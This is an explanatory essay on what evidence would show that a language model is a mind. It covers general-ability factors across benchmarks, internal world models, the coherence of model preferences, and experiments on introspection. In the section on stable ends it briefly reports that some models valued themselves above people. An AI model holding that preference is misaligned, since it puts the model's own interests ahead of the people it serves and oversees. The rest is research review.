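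Later work shows how networks can simplify these beliefs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens. Tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks used about ten, even when they had room for all 242. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate tracking lost information, the networks still began by tracking them separately and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact.

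This is better evidence for a general theory than the similarity scores, because the researchers calculated the shape before looking for it, and a neuroscientist could look for the same shape in an animal that had learned the same sequences. But they could calculate it only because they had designed the source, and nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for such shapes in a language model's responses to ordinary text and found only one candidate that both prediction and intervention supported. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that a theory of ideal predictors doesn't predict how a network will handle sequences unlike any it has seen, which is where two learners could differ most.

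### Predicting people without explaining them

A network might also resemble people in its behavior. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described one such network, Centaur, in *Nature*. They built it by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on text records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices.

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Its average loss was 0.44 per choice, against 0.56 for theirs, so it gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64% instead of 57%. It also predicted choices well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one task with magic carpets, or added a third option to a gambling game that had two. The extra training also made its internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans.

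Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to copy human choices, so these results don't show that a network and a person converged independently. The original Llama didn't have that training, yet its loss of 0.58 was nearly as good as that of the specialised models. But it had learned from human writing, which may well include descriptions of similar experiments.

Critics argue that Centaur isn't a theory of human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, and that it could give a reaction time of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models, which suggests that it was using patterns in the earlier answers instead of understanding the task.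 Other researchers had Centaur make a whole series of choices without seeing a person's previous ones, and its behaviour drifted away from people's.

The objection would remain even if Centaur made none of these mistakes. A tide table compiled from old records can accurately predict high water at one harbour without mentioning the Moon, but it can't predict the tides at a harbour without records. Similarly, Centaur can predict a choice without identifying what in a person produced it, so we can't tell when the prediction will fail or whether it applies to a crow. In the terms of the last section, Centaur is a trained system that itself needs a theory.

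Binz and colleagues reply that a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that several experts had rated. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule didn't, and found that people sometimes followed the best expert even without a tie. A model that mixed the two strategies predicted about as well as Centaur and was easy to understand. This is a good answer for one simple task, but the explanation is in the short model that the researchers wrote afterwards, not in Centaur's 70 billion parameters.

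## What evidence would show that a system is a mind?

An observation is evidence of a mind only if we would be more likely to see it in a mind than in a system that memorises answers, imitates people or plays a character. Centaur's skill at copying human choices is therefore weak evidence that anything inside it works like a human mind.

A sign that few minds show can be much better evidence of a mind than one that nearly all minds show, provided that imitators show it far less often. Suppose we start out thinking that a system is equally likely to be a mind or an imitator, and that 95% of minds like ours would hold a fluent conversation, but so would 90% of good imitators. After a fluent conversation, we should put the chance of a mind at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. Now take a sign that 20% of minds would show but only 2% of imitators. Seeing it should raise our estimate from 50% to 0.20/(0.20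 + 0.02) = 91%, while failing to see it should lower the estimate only to 45%.

Several signs of a mind are stronger evidence than one if the alternative explanations for them differ. Four independent signs, each three times as likely in a system that is a mind as in one that isn't, multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81. But if a system could learn to produce all four by reading what people have written, together they are little more evidence than one. The signs should also be connected inside the system. If a mind is a cluster of properties with a common mechanism, as on Buckner's account, disturbing whatever produces one sign should often affect the others.

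Researchers have tested language models for general ability, internal models of the world, stable goals and self-knowledge. A mind doesn't need self-knowledge, since many animals may lack it, but some forms of it are hard to copy from text.

### Why test scores rise together

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at solving puzzles and remembering lists. Scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.5 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability contributes to all of these scores. Statisticians estimate it with a general factor, one number per person that accounts for as much of the shared variation in scores as possible. If a test correlates at 0.8 with the factor, the factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the differences in scores on that test. On average across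 a set of tests, the factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in people's scores.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, and their scores correlate at 25/50 = 0.5, close to the correlation between real tests. In another theory, abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when reading builds vocabulary. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes the general factor as a summary of scores from a general ability that causes them. Only a general ability of this kind would be a shared mechanism like the one Buckner describes.

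Language models have a stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The choice of tests explains part of the difference from people. Many tests had hundreds of questions, so luck affected the scores less than it does in human testing. On the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests was spatial, which probably also made the factor look stronger.

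The factor might instead reflect model size, since it correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for size. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is partly a proxy for size, and shows that it splits into two factors of similar strength when the analysis accounts for size and rescales the scores. But nearly the same split appeared when that analysis left size out, so the rescaling probably caused it. Controlling for size may also remove real general ability. If larger networks do better at everything because they learn better, size is a cause of that ability.

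*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark did best overall, though separate factors alone predicted unseen answers almost as well. Many of the models were variants of a few base models, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which would produce correlations even if their abilities were unrelated. Krakauer checked this with 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing the upward trend over time reduced the first factor's share from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains some of the factor but not most. Krakauer also reports that the share fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but those figures come from eight and four models, too few to show that the general factor is weakening. *A Neuropsychologically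 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor with a 75% share across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

The most interesting rival explanation is that developers improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI also found a weak second factor in the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models of the time ranked highest. These models were good at acting as agents and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents,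 this is slight evidence for the contingent world.

Epoch AI suggests a benchmark that measures something unusual. If developers haven't trained for it and the general factor still predicts the scores, the deep explanation becomes more likely. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, is fairly close to such a benchmark. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.77 with a general index of ability across 74 models. But developers may well train for creative work, and among models of known size, creativity also correlates at 0.69 with the number of parameters.

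A general factor describes differences between models, so even a perfect answer to Epoch AI's question could miss a mechanism that a model's abilities have in common. If every model had the same mechanism and it worked equally well in all of them, it would produce no such differences and the factor could disappear. To find the mechanism, researchers would have to disable part of one model and see which abilities fail together.

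### An uneven profile

Correlations also can't show how good a model is at any task, because every model could be bad at it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and gives each ability ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 4 for vision and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

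The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten scores. An ordinary average gives GPT-5 57%. Averaging the square roots and squaring the result penalises low scores more and gives 49%. A geometric mean gives 0%, because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recommends looking at a range of such averages, arguing that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's others. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects that equal weighting treats intelligence as a checklist, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent.

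That is a reasonable doubt about whether a system is general, but a weaker one about whether it is a mind. People with severe amnesia also can't store new memories, and they clearly have minds. For Buckner's category, it matters more whether the weakness is connected with other weaknesses, as it is in animals with hippocampal damage.

An uneven profile may also be temporary. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models from 2023 and 2024 scored on parts of a standard adult intelligence test. Five scored at or above the 99th percentile for verbal comprehension. Five scored below the 1st percentile for visual reasoning, and the other scored at the 10th.

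They then gave later models the same kind of algebra puzzle, in which the model has to work out which shapes will balance a scale. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% in words and 28% in pictures, when guessing would have solved 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of each. Scores for spotting what was missing from a picture improved later and by less, from 55% to 80%. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call this kind of visual skill "largely stagnant" and suspect a basic limit in the design of the models, but their own results are evidence against both claims.

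The disappearance of the gap between words and pictures in algebra is better evidence of general ability than a high score on either version, because the network may now use one procedure for both. It could also mean that developers trained the network more on pictures. Comparing the network's internal activity on the two versions would help show which explanation is right.

Tests designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. A person who repeats eight digits backwards has to remember them, whereas a model can consult the whole list in its input, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes with lists of up to 1,600 items. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that this way of defining AGI leaves it unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. An exam can measure what a model is able to do, but minds also do things without being prompted.

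### Predicting planets without gravity

A system with an internal model of its surroundings can do more than repeat familiar patterns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network had such a model. They trained it to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, and then examined what it had learned about gravity.

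Vafa and colleagues' method examines how a learner generalizes from a few examples. Newton's law makes the force between two bodies proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A student who knows this law and sees a few forces will work out the rest correctly, while one who has only learned what orbits look like will guess. When the researchers gave their network some further training on forces, its predictions followed no sensible law, and the formula that best described them changed from one set of solar systems to another.

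The network could predict well without calculating any force because planets follow regular curves, which it could simply continue. Kepler described these curves decades before Newton explained them. The network's failure therefore shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence for a deep model. It doesn't show that the network had no model of the world, since it may have had one closer to Kepler's, or many local rules that work together. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that did better on this kind of test were better at learning new tasks in the same domain.

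Evidence from inside a network can be more direct. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players capture discs by surrounding them. The network was never given a board or the rules, but the researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they changed the activity that recorded the colour of one disc, the network's next moves became legal for the altered board. This happened even with positions that no real game could have reached, so the network could not have relied only on memorised games.

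Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks and found that the networks tended to treat different boards as equivalent when the legal next moves were the same. The two results are compatible, since a network can keep track of the board while it plays and still rely mainly on legal moves when it learns something new, because it was trained to predict legal moves.

Researchers have made similar changes in a full language model. In 2025 a team at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The team found an internal step that represented Texas and replaced it with the pattern for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The team also found that the model represented a rhyming word before it wrote the line leading up to it, and that removing this representation changed the whole line. These experiments test whether the model uses what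 it represents, which the theorem about world models in capable agents does not settle. Block's table would fail these tests because its entries are separate. The main limitation is that, according to the team, the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### Stable ends

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an endangered species. They then checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its choices form a cycle that no ranking can describe. With three outcomes there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of choices, and two are cycles, so random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Preferences became more coherent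 as models grew. Some of these preferences were unwelcome, including some models' valuing of themselves above people.

Imitation could produce the same result. In nearly all human writing that compares the two, people prefer a holiday to a broken leg, and a better imitator will reproduce such rankings more consistently. Both explanations therefore predict that coherence will grow with scale.

Ariba Khan and colleagues object that the preferences may come partly from how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they found that the cultural values models express changed with small differences in presentation, such as whether the model rated options separately or compared them. They also showed that a model that would otherwise stay neutral can appear to have a preference when forced to pick a side. Even a coherent ranking built from forced choices can disappear when "no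 preference" is an option.

People's choices also depend on wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a treatment that would certainly save 200 of 600 patients, but 22% chose it when the description said that 400 would die. We are still confident that people have ends, because they give things up for what they want and return to a goal after interruptions. Tests of models need to include this kind of evidence. If a model ranks saving a species above receiving money, an agent built from it should spend part of its budget on the species during a task in which nobody has asked about its values, and it should still do so when the instructions are reworded. Without such evidence, the results of Mazeika and colleagues support the claim that models give consistent answers more strongly than the claim that they have stable ends.

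### Noticing an inserted thought

Asking a model about its inner life is nearly useless by itself, because its training data are full of people describing theirs. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), first published in October 2025, avoids the problem by giving the model something to notice that isn't in the text:

1. Record the network's activity while it reads a passage in capital letters, and again while it reads the same passage in ordinary letters. The difference is a pattern for "all caps".
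2. Add the pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask whether the model detects an inserted thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. Do the same on control trials, in which nothing is inserted.

With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. A model that answered "yes" at random a fifth of the time would have had a 0.8¹⁰⁰ chance, or about one in five billion, of making no errors in the controls.

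Claude reported an inserted thought before it had mentioned the concept, so it wasn't just reading its own words and noticing that the pattern had pushed it to talk about capital letters. A general inclination to say "yes" isn't enough to explain the reports either, because when Anthropic asked unrelated questions whose answer was plainly "no", the pattern didn't change the answers. Anthropic accepts, though, that some details of Claude's reports, such as calling a thought "overly intense", may be embellishments.

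In another experiment, the researchers put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. When they also inserted the pattern for bread into the network's earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it, as people also do for choices they didn't make. Claude seems to have compared the word with an earlier internal state, though the invented reason shows that the rest of such a report can be unreliable.

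*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on models whose parameters are public. The researchers told each model that half the trials would contain an inserted thought, and a second model judged whether the answer named the right concept or a closely related one. They found that the ability to detect inserted thoughts comes from training after pretraining and depends on several parts of the network working together. Models also detected the thoughts much more often when the researchers suppressed the network's tendency to refuse requests, so the 20% figure may understate what models can do.

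These findings count against the idea that models learn to pass the test just by imitating text. They support the modest conclusion that some models can sometimes monitor some of their own states. A car's dashboard also monitors the car's state, but only for faults its designers anticipated, whereas nobody designed these models to report inserted concepts. Models succeed at this test less often than they show the other three signs, but there may be fewer ways to fake it.

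### Do such results amount to beliefs and desires?

Philosophers disagree about what would show that a system is a mind, partly because they have different theories of what a belief is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Theories differ on whether an internal state represents what it carries information about, what it resembles in structure, or what selection or training shaped it to track. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions of all these theories, and that the usual objections, such as the lack of senses, fail. But beliefs and desires also have to produce steady dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive.

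The case is easier to make for language agents, programs that use a language model to write down observations, goals and plans in English and then act on them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that on one influential theory, having a belief means having a sentence-like state that interacts with other such states according to its content, and these agents have actual sentences. It concludes that a wide range of theories imply that such agents can believe and want things. The version of functionalism that requires the same internal organisation as scientists find in human minds does not imply this.

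Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They refuse to start from a theory of mind, or from facts such as that a model "just" predicts tokens, since one could equally say that a brain is just cells exchanging chemicals. They start from what people see models do:

1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions.
2. To answer a question, it has to understand the question and know something.
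3. Whoever knows something believes it.
4. Making a suggestion is an action, and actions involve intentions and desires.

A system's mistakes don't refute Cappelen and Dever's argument, because people make mistakes too. The argument's weak point is its first step, that the system answers questions. Block's lookup table also produces a sensible reply to every question. If that counts as answering, then answering doesn't require knowledge. If it doesn't count, we have to look inside a system before we can say that it answers questions, so Cappelen and Dever can't use that claim as their starting point. The experiments on internal models therefore support their conclusion better than their own argument does.

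Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that thinkers are by nature rational, that ChatGPT doesn't respond rationally to evidence, and that it therefore doesn't think. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) replies that some thought isn't rational. The word "salt" brings "pepper" to mind without any reasoning, and models might think only by such associations. Both positions have become harder to defend as models have got better at mathematics, because each step in a correct proof has to follow from earlier ones, and associations alone would rarely produce hundreds of such steps.

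Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have proposed a more practical standard, which researchers can apply without first agreeing on a theory of mind. They count an internal state as a belief to the extent that it is usually accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, works the same way across subjects, and affects what the system does. The Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but it has only one subject.

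### Model, conversation or character?

Murray Shanahan suggests thinking of a language model as playing a role. When a chatbot says that it wants to help, the wish belongs to the character, as jealousy belongs to Othello rather than the actor. This explains why a model can be cheerful in one conversation and gloomy in another. But an actor's pretended goals don't usually control what the actor does outside the play. If a character's goals control what a system does over thousands of steps, calling them pretended makes little difference to predictions of its behavior.

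Shanahan's comparison also makes it unclear which thing might have the mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argues that the model itself (the trained parameters) is a poor candidate for the partner in a conversation, because it supports many characters with incompatible views at the same time. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one computer may handle many conversations in turn and one conversation may move between computers. Chalmers prefers a "virtual instance" of the model, which is tied to the conversation and persists even if the hardware changes. To avoid assuming that this instance has a mind, he attributes "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning whatever states make its behaviour interpretable as belief.

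*Where is the Mind?* (2026) finds support for this view in how transformers work. As the network processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to produce later tokens, so earlier states affect later ones somewhat as memories do. The paper also treats characters as serious candidates for being the mind. Researchers have found directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits, and pushing the activity along one of them changes the character. The mind might then be a character within one conversation, or a single character shared across many conversations.

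Whether the candidate mind is the model, a conversation or a character affects what the four signs can show together. A high score for mathematics describes the model, since every conversation can draw on that ability. A score of zero for long-term memory also describes the model, although information from earlier in a conversation remains available within it. Preferences may belong to a character and change when the prompt calls for a different one. An inserted thought exists in only one conversation. The four signs would count together as evidence of one mind only if they appeared in the same conversation and the same character.

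| Sign | Result so far | Strongest rival explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | One factor accounts for about half to three-quarters of the variation in most large comparisons; profiles are uneven, but some gaps have closed | Larger and newer models are better at everything because developers train for everything | Disabling part of one model and seeing which abilities fail together |
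| World model | Altering an internal board or place changes the output to match; a network that predicts orbits did not learn Newton's law | Many local rules that work only on familiar data | Altering one internal state and checking its effects across many new tasks |
| Stable ends | Choices become more coherent with scale, but values can change with presentation | Imitation of common human rankings, or the effect of forced choices | Whether an agent gives something up for the same end in differently worded tasks |
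| Self-knowledge | Claude Opus 4.1 named inserted concepts in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 controls | A narrow detector of unusual activity, with an invented story around it | Whether the model can report states that arise naturally and use the reports to correct its mistakes |
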